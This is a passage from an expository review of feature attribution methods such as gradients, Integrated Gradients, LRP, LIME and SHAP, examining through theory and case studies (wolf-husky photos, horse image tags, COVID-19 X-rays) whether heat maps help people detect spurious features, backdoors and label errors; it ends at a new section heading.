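# Tests of Whether Feature Attributions Help People Find Spurious Correlations, Backdoors and Label Errors

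## Attribution methods, planted bugs and the dispute over disagreement

Feature attribution is a way of explaining a single prediction of a machine-learning model. An attribution method takes a trained model and one input and scores how much each feature of that input contributed to the prediction. A feature may be a pixel, a word or a column of a table. For images, researchers usually display the scores as colour over the pixels and call the result a heat map or saliency map.

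People often compute such scores to look for faults. A hospital that trains a network to detect cancer cannot list in advance every spurious pattern in its data that the network might exploit, so someone checks whether the regions highlighted in the heat maps make medical sense. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) point out in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* that this check assumes the attribution method works and misses no influential feature. Researchers have tested the assumption by putting a known fault into a model and checking whether the attributions mark it, and whether people who see the attributions find it. The results also bear on a dispute over what it means when two attribution methods give conflicting scores for the same prediction.

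### How the methods compute their scores

Let $f(x)$ be the model's output for the input $x$ (in a classifier, usually the score of one class) and $\phi_i$ the attribution of feature $i$. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) collects the formulas for most of the methods in use.

The gradient method takes the derivative $\partial f/\partial x_i$, which measures how fast the output would change if the feature changed slightly. A feature can matter a great deal and still have a gradient near zero, because the output may have levelled off as that feature increased. SmoothGrad averages the gradients from many copies of the input, each with different random noise added. This makes the maps less speckled, though Zhou and colleagues remark that it is not clear why a correct map should be smooth.

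Integrated Gradients compares the input with a baseline $x'$, a reference input such as an all-black image, and adds up the gradients along the straight line between the two:

$$\phi_i = \bar g_i\,(x_i - x'_i), \qquad \bar g_i = \int_0^1 g_i\bigl((1-t)\,x' + t\,x\bigr)\,dt$$

Here $g_i$ is the gradient for feature $i$, and $\bar g_i$ is its average along the line from the baseline at $t=0$ to the input at $t=1$. The scores then sum exactly to $f(x)-f(x')$, a property called completeness.

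Guided Backpropagation modifies how gradients are calculated at rectified linear units (ReLUs), which many image networks contain. A ReLU passes on positive values and outputs zero for negative ones. Guided Backpropagation discards negative gradients at each ReLU as it works back from the output to the pixels.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output value and distributes it backwards, one layer at a time. Each unit $j$ has a relevance $R_j$, which the method divides among the units $i$ that feed it, in proportion to what each of them contributed:

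$$R_i=\sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'} w_{i'j}}\, R_j$$

Here $x_i$ is the activation of unit $i$, and $w_{ij}$ is the weight of its connection to unit $j$. Variants of LRP differ in how they treat negative contributions and very small denominators.

Grad-CAM highlights a coarse region of an image using the feature maps of the network's last convolutional layer, which show roughly where certain patterns occur. It weights each map by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that map, sums the weighted maps, sets negative values to zero and stretches the result to the size of the image.

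LIME and the general-purpose version of SHAP work without access to the network's internals. LIME repeatedly hides random parts of the input, records the output, and fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to versions that resemble the original. The linear model's coefficients are the attributions. SHAP estimates Shapley values, which come from a rule Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a joint payoff among players. If $v(S)$ is the expected output when only the features in the set $S$ are available, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is the change in $v$ when $i$ is added, averaged over every order in which the features can be added one at a time. With $d$ features there are $2^d$ sets to evaluate, so beyond about 20 features the software generally has to sample or exploit the model's structure.

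Some of these methods give identical results under certain conditions. On a ReLU network without bias terms, one common form of LRP equals the gradient multiplied by the input, as does Integrated Gradients when computed in a single step from a baseline of zero. Agreement between two such maps follows from the algebra, so it adds no evidence about the model.

### Three kinds of fault, and why experimenters plant them

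A spurious feature is an input feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a cancer centre prints a small timestamp in the corner of its X-rays. Its images contain far more cancers than those of a general hospital, so a network trained on both collections can learn to use the timestamp to predict cancer. In the best-known demonstration, a classifier tells wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. A backdoor, or trojan, is an association that someone implants in a model so that a chosen trigger in the input causes a chosen wrong output. A traffic-sign classifier with a backdoor might recognise every stop sign except those with a small yellow sticker, which it labels as speed limit signs. A label error is a training example with the wrong label, such as a photograph of a cat labelled "dog".

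A heat map could mark a timestamp or a sticker because each occupies a particular part of the image. It is much less obvious what a heat map should look like for a mislabeled photograph of a cat, where the label is wrong but nothing in the image is.

People want explanations because nobody knows which faults a model has picked up from natural data, but for the same reason they can't check whether an explanation is right. *XAI-Units* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, describes the usual metrics as a rough guide to how methods compare, since in most cases no true attribution exists to score them against. Experimenters who plant a fault themselves can check the explanation, because they know which images carry a timestamp and which pixels it covers, which trigger activates the backdoor, or which training examples they relabelled.

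Knowing where the timestamp is does not establish that the model uses it. The model might rely on the tumours instead, in which case a heat map that leaves the corner blank is correct. Zhou and colleagues raise this objection to an earlier data set of dogs and birds, in which Adebayo and colleagues (2020) tied the background perfectly to the label and treated the background as the correct attribution. When Zhou's group trained a model on those images, it reached high accuracy from the background alone, from the animal alone and from both together, so treating the background as the correct attribution was not valid.

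Their own remedy is to make the original image content less predictive of the label. They keep each image's original label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise, then add the watermark according to the new label. A two-class model that ignores the watermark then has an expected accuracy of at most $\max(r, 1-r)$. With $r = 0.5$, the original content doesn't help predict the label, so any accuracy well above 50% has to come from the watermark. On 200 test images, a model that ignored the watermark would get 60% or more right by chance about three times in a thousand, and 95% practically never.

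Even then, the answer key can miss regions that the model uses. Suppose that positive images carry a watermark along the top edge and negative images carry one along the bottom edge. A model can call an image negative because the top edge is empty, and a heat map that highlights the empty strip is then correct. The answer key therefore has to include every region that any version of the manipulation touches. For a single feature that experimenters can add and remove at will, such as a backdoor trigger, they can check more directly by running the model on pairs of inputs with and without the feature and comparing the outputs.

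### Two readings of a disagreement

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at technology and finance companies in the United States about what counts as a disagreement between methods. Of the 25, 22 said that they almost always run several methods on the same prediction. A disagreement, for 21 of them, meant different sets of top features; 19 also counted opposite signs, and 18 a different order among the top features. Different raw values did not bother them, and all but one thought that the values were not comparable, since LIME returns the coefficients of a linear model and SHAP returns Shapley values. One participant described a loan refusal where bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another, and would trust the prediction only with the first explanation.

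That remark assumes the error reading of disagreement, on which at least one of two methods that disagree about a prediction misdescribes the model. It also relies on plausibility to choose between them, which is a risky way to look for faults because a faulty model may well have implausible reasons for its predictions. On the question reading, both methods can be right because they answer different questions about the model.

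The view that disagreement reflects error has some merit, because some attributions are bad answers to any sensible question. Zhou and colleagues observe that LIME and SHAP define attribution differently, yet either would be plainly wrong if it highlighted features that the model ignores completely. Guided Backpropagation comes close to doing this. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of image classifiers with random numbers and found that the method's maps looked much the same as before. Sarpong and Commey still list the method as failing that check in 2026, but they caution that such a check tests one implementation on one data set. If a map hardly changes when the model's learned weights are gone, its conflict with other maps is poor evidence that the methods address subtly different questions.

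The argument that attribution methods disagree because they answer different questions starts from the choice of baseline. In *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, Koenen and Wright (2024) trained a small network on artificial data in which the outcome is $X_1 + X_2 + X_3^2 + X_4$ plus noise, and $X_2$ averages 2. If the network has learned the formula perfectly, the gradient for $X_2$ in a case with $X_2 = 2$ is 1, because the output rises by one for each unit of $X_2$. Integrated Gradients gives 2 from a baseline of zero and 0 from a baseline of average values, because 2 is the average of $X_2$. All three numbers are correct. Koenen and Wright conclude that the choice of baseline makes methods "answer different questions", and that most of the disagreement they observed comes from how methods measure an effect, with the quality of the explanations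 playing a smaller part. They also argue that gradients fail as a measure of what a feature contributed to a particular prediction, so it is an error to read a gradient as a contribution even when it correctly measures sensitivity.

Sarpong and Commey turn the question reading into a principle. A disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share a baseline, a notion of an absent feature and other mathematical choices. Otherwise it reflects those choices. This seems right, but it makes the question reading nearly irrefutable, because any two distinct methods differ in some choice and a defender can always blame the conflict on that difference. The principle also gives no way to tell whether either method answers the user's question.

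Other papers are harder to place in this dispute. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) suggests that methods disagree partly because a model's decision generally has no single true internal reason, and warns that a bank could exploit this to hide discrimination by choosing the explanation that looks most innocent. The review *Why do explanations fail?* (2024) finds that most authors treat disagreement as a problem that confuses users and lowers their trust, while some value it as diversity and others see it as a sign that the classifier itself is not robust. *XALIGN* (2026), which presents a visual tool for comparing explanations, treats disagreement as a source of insight into the model.

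Some researchers try to reduce the disagreement. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) adds agreement between explanation methods to the model's training objective. *GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreement to differences in how methods handle feature interactions and correlated features, and divides the data into regions where these differences matter as little as possible. Within such a region, the methods' different questions have nearly the same answer. Neither approach by itself shows that the answer the methods agree on is correct.

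### Two correlated features

Correlation between features is the source of a long-running dispute about Shapley values, and a small example illustrates it. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, consider a model with two binary features that are always equal and are 1 with probability 1/2. The model outputs the first feature and ignores the second, so $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$. The average output is 1/2. For the input (1, 1) the output is 1, so the Shapley values must divide a difference of 1/2 between the two features.

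Computing Shapley values requires defining the model's expected output when a feature is missing. One option is to draw the missing value at random from that feature's overall distribution, which breaks its correlation with the other features. The other option preserves the correlation by drawing only values that occur together with the known features.

| Features available | Expected output, correlation broken | Expected output, correlation respected |
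|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| feature 1 | 1 | 1 |
| feature 2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

Only the row for feature 2 differs. If the correlation is respected, knowing that feature 2 is 1 means that feature 1 and the output must also be 1. Each Shapley value averages a feature's contribution over the two orders in which the features can be added. With the correlation broken, feature 1 contributes 1/2 in either order and feature 2 contributes nothing, so the Shapley values are 1/2 and 0. With the correlation respected, whichever feature is added first contributes the whole 1/2 and the other contributes nothing, so both values are 1/4.

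Janzing and colleagues call the correlation-respecting version flawed because it credits a feature that the model does not use. Their causal argument is that a program's inputs cause its output, so to learn what one input does, one should set it by hand and leave the others at their natural distribution. This breaks the correlation. The drawback is that the model must then process inputs such as (1, 0), which never occur in the data and on which a complicated model may behave oddly.

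Shapley's theorem cannot settle the dispute, because it identifies a unique fair division only once the payoffs are fixed. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) shows that a model can be turned into a game with payoffs in several ways, each with its own Shapley values.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, defend both versions and argue that the choice between them depends on the application. The pair (1/2, 0) shows which feature the model uses, while (1/4, 1/4) shows which features carry information about its output. In a test on loan data, they ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, then replaced up to ten of them, in that order, with their average values. The predicted odds of default fell much further when the ranking came from the correlation-breaking version, as expected, since altering a feature that the model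 does not use leaves the prediction unchanged. A second test used gene measurements from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The model, a linear one that keeps only a few features from each correlated group, was just a means of finding those 40 genes, and the correlation-respecting version recovered more of them.

Someone who holds the error reading can accept the gene result, because its target lies outside the model. But the correlation-respecting version is also useful for auditing models. When Chen and colleagues left body mass index out of a model of mortality, it still received credit because it correlated with the features that stayed in. The same effect could reveal that a model depends on a sensitive attribute through proxies. For debugging, *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) recommends the version that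 breaks the correlation, because it can show whether a model depends on body mass index or on weight.

The choice matters when someone is looking for a planted bug. Suppose feature 1 in the small example is a tumour and feature 2 is the timestamp. The model correctly relies on the tumour alone, but the correlation-respecting values give the timestamp half of the credit. This is a false alarm for someone checking whether the model uses the timestamp, though the same values may be useful for measuring the information each feature carries.

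### Testing explanations by what people do with them

A downstream test scores an explanation by how well someone performs a task with it, such as detecting a planted bug. The usual framework for such tests comes from *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017), which distinguishes three levels of evaluation.

Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real users on real tasks, such as doctors making diagnoses. It gives the most direct evidence but is the most expensive, and Doshi-Velez and Kim set a demanding baseline for it, which is how much explanations written by other people would help. Human-grounded evaluation simplifies the task but keeps its essence, so that lay people can take part. Participants may have to predict the model's output from an explanation, say what change in the input would alter the output, or pick the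 better of two explanations. The last of these is the weakest test of whether explanations help people find faults, because people can easily prefer a tidy heat map that leaves out the fault.

Functionally-grounded evaluation scores explanations by a formal proxy, without human participants. It costs little, and Doshi-Velez and Kim think it most appropriate where experiments with people have already validated the kind of model in question. But the proxies can mislead. A popular one removes the feature with the highest score and measures how far the prediction drops. Zhou and colleagues give the counterexample of a model that outputs yes if either of two features is present. When both are present, removing one changes nothing, so the proxy scores an important feature as useless. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) formalizes the wider problem: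 two measures of faithfulness conflict when they rank the same two explanations in opposite order for the same model and input. The choice of measure then partly determines which explanation ranks higher, so trying to settle a disagreement between explanations this way leads to another about which measure to use. Checking a heat map against a planted watermark also needs no participants, but in that case the correct answer is known.

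Experiments with people also need a control condition, in which a group of participants does the same task without the explanation under test. *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) calls for comparing doctors who have an explainable system with a reasonable baseline. If 60% of participants with heat maps notice the timestamp, but 55% of those who see only the X-rays notice it too, the heat maps have helped very little.

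The chance level is the score expected from guessing, which is 50% on a yes-or-no question and 25% on a choice among four. Small groups can beat it by luck. Guessing on 20 yes-or-no questions gives 13 or more right answers about 13% of the time. A rating scale from "would not deploy" to "would deploy" has no chance level, because no point on it corresponds to guessing. Researchers can only compare one group's ratings with another's.

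A blinded participant does not know the fact that would give the answer away. In a drug trial, this is usually which treatment the patient receives. In a test of bug-finding, it may be which explanation method is on the screen, but it matters more whether the participant knows what fault to look for. Someone who has heard that the model may rely on timestamps only needs to check one corner of each heat map. Someone who hasn't must notice that the corner is bright, work out what is printed there and decide that it should not affect the model's prediction.

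## What theory says an attribution can reveal about a spurious feature

A heat map can help someone find a spurious feature, such as a timestamp, only if its scores depend on whether the model uses that feature. For several popular methods, this dependence can provably fail. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that someone using Integrated Gradients or SHAP may do no better than guessing at how a model behaves near an input.

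### Two models with the same attribution

The proof uses two properties. One is completeness, which Integrated Gradients satisfies for a single baseline input. The general form averages the output over a baseline distribution $\mu$:

$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}\, f(X)$$

SHAP uses the training data as its baseline. The other property, linearity, concerns models that add up a separate function of each feature. A method is linear if it gives each feature in such a model the score that feature would get if its function were the whole model. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties.

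With only one feature, completeness fixes the score. Let $x$ be the opacity of a watermark, with 0 as the baseline (no watermark) and 1 as the input (fully visible). Compare the models $f(x)=x$ and $f(x)=\min(1,2x)$. Both output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so every complete method gives the watermark a score of 1 in both. But if the watermark fades from 1 to 0.9, the first model's output drops to 0.9 while the second's stays at 1, because it levels off at $x=0.5$. Models that behave identically near the input can also get different scores. The constant model $f(x)=1$ matches $\min(1,2x)$ there, but its score for the watermark is 0.

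All complete methods agree about these models, but their agreement doesn't help someone who wants to know about small changes. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows more generally that methods satisfying the usual axioms tend to produce similar attributions. When SHAP and Integrated Gradients both highlight a watermark, they may agree partly because they share axioms.

### The theorem and its reach

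Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's problem as a hypothesis test. Under the null hypothesis the model belongs to a set $\mathcal F_0$, such as the models whose output ignores small changes in the watermark. Under the alternative it belongs to a set $\mathcal F_1$ of models whose output responds. The user sees only the attribution $\phi$ and rejects the null hypothesis with probability $h(\phi)$. Two numbers measure the user's success:

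$$\text{specificity} = \inf_{f\in\mathcal F_0}\bigl[1-h(\phi(f))\bigr], \qquad \text{sensitivity} = \inf_{f\in\mathcal F_1} h(\phi(f))$$

Specificity is the probability of clearing a model that ignores the change, and sensitivity is the probability of catching one that responds. The infimum means that each number comes from the model on which the user does worst. For any complete and linear method, and any two behaviours that the user wants to tell apart near the input, the theorem states that

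$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

A user who ignores the attribution and flips a coin gets a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.5 each. One who always rejects gets a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. In both cases the two add up to 1, and no rule for reading the attribution can achieve a higher sum.

The watermark example shows why. Suppose the user rejects with probability $p$ on seeing a score of 1. The small change does not affect the output of $\min(1,2x)$, so specificity is at most $1-p$. It does affect the output of the model $x$, so sensitivity is at most $p$. The general proof builds a similar pair for any two behaviours. It keeps each model's required behaviour near the input and changes the model further away, where the baseline has some weight, to give the attribution any desired value.

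This construction needs a baseline with some weight outside the range of changes. For SHAP, one suitable training example is enough. The construction also needs a model class rich enough to join the chosen behaviour near the input to a piecewise linear function elsewhere, which ReLU networks of moderate size can do. Linear models are too simple, and attributions do reveal how they behave. The theorem does not cover gradients, SmoothGrad or LIME. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient allows a test with specificity and sensitivity both equal to 1 if the range of changes is small enough.

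They apply the theorem to spurious features by asking whether the output stays the same as a feature increases by up to some amount $\delta$, or changes by at least $\varepsilon$. This is only part of the task of finding a spurious feature, because the user must already have a particular feature in mind and the test does not distinguish illegitimate features from legitimate ones.

Someone worried about a watermark may also care more about what happens when it is removed than when it fades slightly. In the one-feature example, completeness answers that question exactly, since both outputs fall by 1 when the watermark is removed. The theorem does not apply here if the baseline is the image without the watermark, because the range of changes then includes the baseline. The gradient of $\min(1,2x)$ at the input is 0, so it would miss a watermark that accounts for the entire output. The conflicting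 scores of 1 and 0 are correct answers to different questions, as the question reading holds.

That defence weakens when features interact. Suppose a watermark lowers the cancer score by 1 on a scan without a lesion and raises it by 1 on a scan with one. For a scan with both, compared with a baseline with neither, the watermark contributes −1 if it is added before the lesion and +1 if it is added after, so its Shapley value is the average, 0. Erasing the watermark from the scan would still lower the score by 1. A user who concludes from the zero that the model ignores the watermark would be wrong about the effect of small changes to it and of removing it.

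### From "can fail" to "does fail"

The theorem concerns the worst model in a class, but a hospital has one network, trained in the ordinary way on real data. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that classical significance tests also use a worst-case standard. They accept, though, that their theory does not rule out the possibility that the training process helps. The worst case seems the right standard for a backdoor, because an attacker may choose the model to defeat inspection. For a shortcut that a network learned by accident, it would be more useful to know how often the attributions mislead.

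They give one theoretical result about averages, for models $f(x)=ax^n-x$ at the input 1, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. For baselines where $x^n$ averages between 1/2 and 1, they put the probability that the attribution and the slope have opposite signs at between 25% and 50%. This holds if the baseline averages zero, a condition that the printed proposition omits. With $n=2$ and a baseline of exactly 0.8, the signs differ for only about 2% of the models, so even the average result depends on how far the baseline is from the input.

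Their experiments address the objection more directly. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular data sets and three image data sets, then sampled 20 test examples. To determine whether a model actually responds to a feature, they varied the feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recorded the outputs. They counted the model as responding if the output varied more than it did for 80% of features. They then checked whether the size of the attribution predicted this, using 40 different cut-offs.

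SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost every test. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but no method clearly beat guessing on the images. Integrated Gradients generally did worse with a baseline of all zeros than with one that set each feature to its minimum, and a user can't know in advance which baseline will work better.

These results make it hard to argue that ordinary training makes the methods reliable, at least for the question Bilodeau and colleagues asked. But in the image experiments each feature was a single pixel, ten pixels were sampled per test, and there was no planted watermark. A watermark covers many pixels, and removing it may change the output a great deal. A method could be very poor at ranking the effects of slight changes to single pixels and still highlight a watermark.

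Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) later studied what extra knowledge about a model would make an attribution useful. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, they assume the model belongs to a known class of functions. They compare the functions in that class that match the model's prediction at one input with those that also match the explanation. The explanation is informative if the second set is strictly less able to fit random labels, a standard measure of complexity. By this definition, gradients are uninformative about differentiable functions in general, and even about those that stay very close to a straight line, because a small wiggle can have any slope. Gradients become informative when the function has small gradients and little curvature. SHAP is uninformative about decision trees in general but informative about shallow ones.

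This qualifies the gradient's perfect score in the earlier paper, which holds only for sufficiently small changes. It also means that anyone who argues that real networks behave better than the worst case must name the property responsible and check that the network has it.

Enouen and Liu (2025), in *InstaSHAP*, object that the tests are unfair to SHAP because they use a score at one point to describe the function across a neighbourhood. Their example is the function $\cos(2\pi x_1)+\sin(2\pi x_2)$, with both features spread evenly between −1 and 1. At $x_1=1/4$, the cosine and the first feature's Shapley value are both zero, but the function still depends on $x_1$. They propose recomputing the Shapley values as the feature varies and examining the resulting curve. This works in the watermark example because the curve for $\min(1,2x)$ is flat near the input and the curve for $x$ is not.

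The proposal is a significant concession, since a user who follows it no longer interprets one attribution on its own. Enouen and Liu also prove that the curves identify every model in a class only if the class contains no feature interactions. As a practical check, they suggest training a generalized additive model, which sums a separate curve for each feature, on the same data. If it matches the original model's accuracy, they consider SHAP broadly trustworthy for that task. They find a large accuracy gap on tasks such as bird classification from photographs, so the check gives the least support for trusting SHAP on images, where people most often look at heat maps.

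### Running the model on changed inputs

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the same direct check that works for a backdoor trigger, which is to change the feature and run the model again. They prove a guarantee for models whose output changes by at most $L$ times the change in the input. The user draws $n$ values of the feature at random from a range of width $\delta$ and reports a response if any of the outputs reveals one. This never accuses a model that ignores the feature, and it catches one whose output moves by $\varepsilon$ with probability

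$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

The fraction arises because an output that has moved by $\varepsilon$ at some value of the feature cannot return to its original value within a distance of $\varepsilon/L$ on either side. An evaluation anywhere in that stretch, which is about $2\varepsilon/L$ long, therefore detects the response. For $L=1$, a 5% change in the feature and a 1% change in the output, the fraction is 0.4, and five evaluations detect the response 92% of the time.

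The number of evaluations needed rises steeply with the number of features. For ten pixels of a watermark and the same settings, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that over 90% sensitivity takes roughly 20,000 evaluations. That fits a chance of $0.4^{10}$, about one in 10,000, that a random draw lands in the revealing region. It is still fewer than the 50,000 evaluations per explained example behind their SHAP estimates for tabular data (100 background examples times 500 feature subsets). Bilodeau and colleagues also show that no test can do much better in the worst case, although a model with more structure may need far fewer evaluations.

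The larger drawback is that the user has to know which pixels to change. A heat map is attractive because it might point to a fault that nobody had suspected, whereas random changes to an image's pixels could never cover all the possibilities. Repeated evaluation therefore works well only when the user already suspects a particular feature. Even then, it shows only that the output depends on the feature, not whether that dependence is a fault.

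### Features that help without predicting the label

A model can depend heavily on a feature that, on its own, carries no information about the label. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) describe a minimal example in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*. The label $z$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature is the label plus noise, $x_1=z+\eta$, and the second is the noise alone, $x_2=\eta$. The model $f=x_1-x_2$ cancels the noise and recovers the label perfectly.

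In an example with label 1 and noise 3, the features are 4 and 3, and the output is 1. The gradient is 1 for the first feature and −1 for the second, so gradient times input gives scores of +4 and −3. The second feature alone carries no information about the label, yet its score is almost as large in magnitude as that of the informative feature.

Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives the same pair of scores. So does the version of SHAP that breaks correlations, if the noise averages zero. The version that preserves correlations, which in the earlier example of two equal features credited one that the model ignores, also gives the suppressor a nonzero score. If the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 3, this version's scores are about 0.71 and 0.29. Wilming and colleagues derived formulas for a more general form of the problem and found that LIME and counterfactual explanations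 credit the suppressor too. The suppressor's weight in the model can be more than twice that of the informative feature, so looking only at the top-ranked features won't necessarily exclude it.

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) had already proposed defining a feature's importance by its statistical dependence on the label. In *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024), Haufe, Wilming and colleagues state the requirement as the statistical association property. A method has this property if every feature it gives a non-zero score is, by itself, statistically associated with the label. The score of −3 violates it. Some methods that use the data distribution do satisfy it in the linear example. One of them, Pattern, scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output, which is 1 for the first feature and 0 for the second.

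Whether −3 is an error depends on what the score is supposed to describe. If the first input stays at 4 and the second falls from 3 to 2, the output rises from 1 to 2, and the score correctly reflects that dependence. But if the noise itself had been 2 instead of 3, both features would have been lower by 1 and the output would still be 1. In that sense the model is insensitive to the noise, because subtracting the second feature cancels it. Haufe and colleagues conclude that such cases cast doubt on the idea of a model "using" a feature. They also acknowledge that regulators, doctors and developers want different information, and that no single explanation supplies all of it.

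The score therefore correctly describes the model's function, but someone looking for bugs can easily misread it as showing how the feature relates to the label. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure rises with age, so a good model adjusts for age, and age gets a high score. A doctor who concludes that the model treats old age as a sign of the disease may reject the model for making a useful adjustment.

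The same confusion can arise with a hospital tag. The tag may be a shortcut, like the cancer centre's timestamp. But if cancer is equally common at two hospitals and one has a brighter scanner, the tag may only help the model correct for brightness. A heat map could highlight the tag either way. Developers should stop the model from using the tag if it is a shortcut, but if it corrects for brightness, removing it would make the predictions worse. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) note that a watermark across an object could also act as a suppressor, though in their experiment heat maps marked watermarks largely regardless of what the model had learned about them.

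Haufe and colleagues regard the association property as necessary for any method meant to diagnose models, but this is too strong as a general rule. Suppose two independent binary features are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the label is 1 exactly when they differ. Neither feature alone is associated with the label, so a method with the property must score both at zero, even though together they determine the label. The requirement makes more sense for a shortcut that predicts the label by itself, such as a hospital tag. In that case, developers can test for association in the training data without any attribution, then change the tag to see whether the model depends on it.

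## Case reports, and heat maps checked against planted answers

Heat maps owe much of their reputation for revealing unsuspected faults to a few striking cases.

### Huskies, horses and chest X-rays

In *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), the paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They chose 20 training photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow, or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal's colour, position or pose. The researchers therefore knew from the training data and the outputs that the classifier relied on snow before they used LIME to test whether other people would spot the fault.

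Twenty-seven graduate students, who had all taken at least one graduate course in machine learning, saw ten of the classifier's predictions without explanations. Eight predictions were right, and the two mistakes were a wolf without snow and a husky in snow. The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world and how they thought it told wolves from huskies. They then saw the same pictures with LIME's explanations and answered again. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow or the background rose from 12 to 25.

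The study had no control condition. Some of the 15 students who missed the snow at first might have noticed it on a second look without LIME, especially as both of the classifier's mistakes hinted at it. The students never saw a sound classifier, so the result doesn't show how often explanations make people distrust a good model. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was small, and a later, larger study used the husky task again.

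A second study in the same paper had more participants and asked them to choose between two classifiers, so guessing would be right half the time. Both classifiers sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism. One was trained on the original posts, where headers and authors' names give away the answer, and the other on posts with many of those clues removed. The first was more accurate on test posts from the newsgroups (94.0% against 88.6%) but less accurate on web pages about the same subjects (57.3% against 69.0%). Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, 100 in each condition, compared explanations of both classifiers and chose the one they expected to do better in the real world. They chose well in every condition and best with LIME, even though the better choice had the lower test accuracy on the posts. But everyone saw explanations, so we don't know how well people would have chosen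 from the posts and predictions alone.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found a shortcut that nobody had planted. They compared a deep network with a classifier that used Fisher vectors, an older technique. Both were trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs, and both recognised horses well. The LRP maps for the deep network highlighted the horse and its rider, while those for the Fisher vector classifier concentrated on the lower left corner, where a tag named the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had this previously unnoticed tag.

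The researchers confirmed the shortcut by editing pictures. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's decision but barely changed the deep network's. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's prediction from car to horse. LRP had shown the researchers where to edit, but the results show that the Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag even if one doubts LRP.

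In the same paper, the researchers inspected heat maps for all 20 classes without noticing that the deep network recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding around the photograph. This padding fills out a photograph to a square, and for aeroplanes it was mostly plain blue. They found the problem with Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), a semi-automated tool that computes heat maps for a whole set of images and groups the similar ones. One group of aeroplane maps led them to examine the image borders, and they then found that changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

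The third well-known case comes from medicine. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, tested networks that diagnose COVID-19 from chest X-rays and found that they appeared accurate but failed in new hospitals. The peer-reviewed version appeared in Nature Machine Intelligence (Allen School, University of Washington, 2021). To find out what the networks were using, the researchers used heat maps, generative models that transform an X-ray, and edits made by hand. They concluded that the networks relied on confounding factors instead of signs of disease. Some of the maps did highlight medically relevant areas (Physics World, *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*), so a doctor who saw only those maps might have been reassured.

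The drop in accuracy shows that something the networks had learned did not carry over, but it doesn't identify the shortcut. The edits are more specific because each one tests a particular feature. DeGrave and colleagues also warn that good results on outside data do not prove a model sound. Two hospitals may share the same shortcut, for instance. Models trained on images from a single region, which one might expect to contain fewer confounders, suffered a similar drop, according to the Allen School.

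Later work on COVID-19 X-rays found shortcuts without using heat maps. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes detectors for particular cues, such as image sharpness or contrast. If a detector can separate positive from negative X-rays, the data contain that shortcut. Both cues were found in COVIDx, an open collection, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. The method shows only that a shortcut is available, and a given model may not use it. But it can detect sharpness, which is a property of the whole image, so it's hard to say where a heat map should mark it.

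These reports all describe faults that someone found, so they don't show how many faults the maps missed. Calculating a miss rate requires a set of models with known faults and a count of how many the maps failed to reveal. Calculating a false-alarm rate requires sound models and a count of how many looked faulty in the maps. False alarms also tend to go unreported, because a researcher who edits a highlighted region and sees no effect has little to publish.

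Judging maps by eye also introduces bias. Early papers on attribution often judged a map by whether it highlighted what a person would consider important. *AttributionLab* (2023) points out that a network may use different features than people do, in which case a plausible map is rated too highly.

### Watermarks that the model had no reason to use

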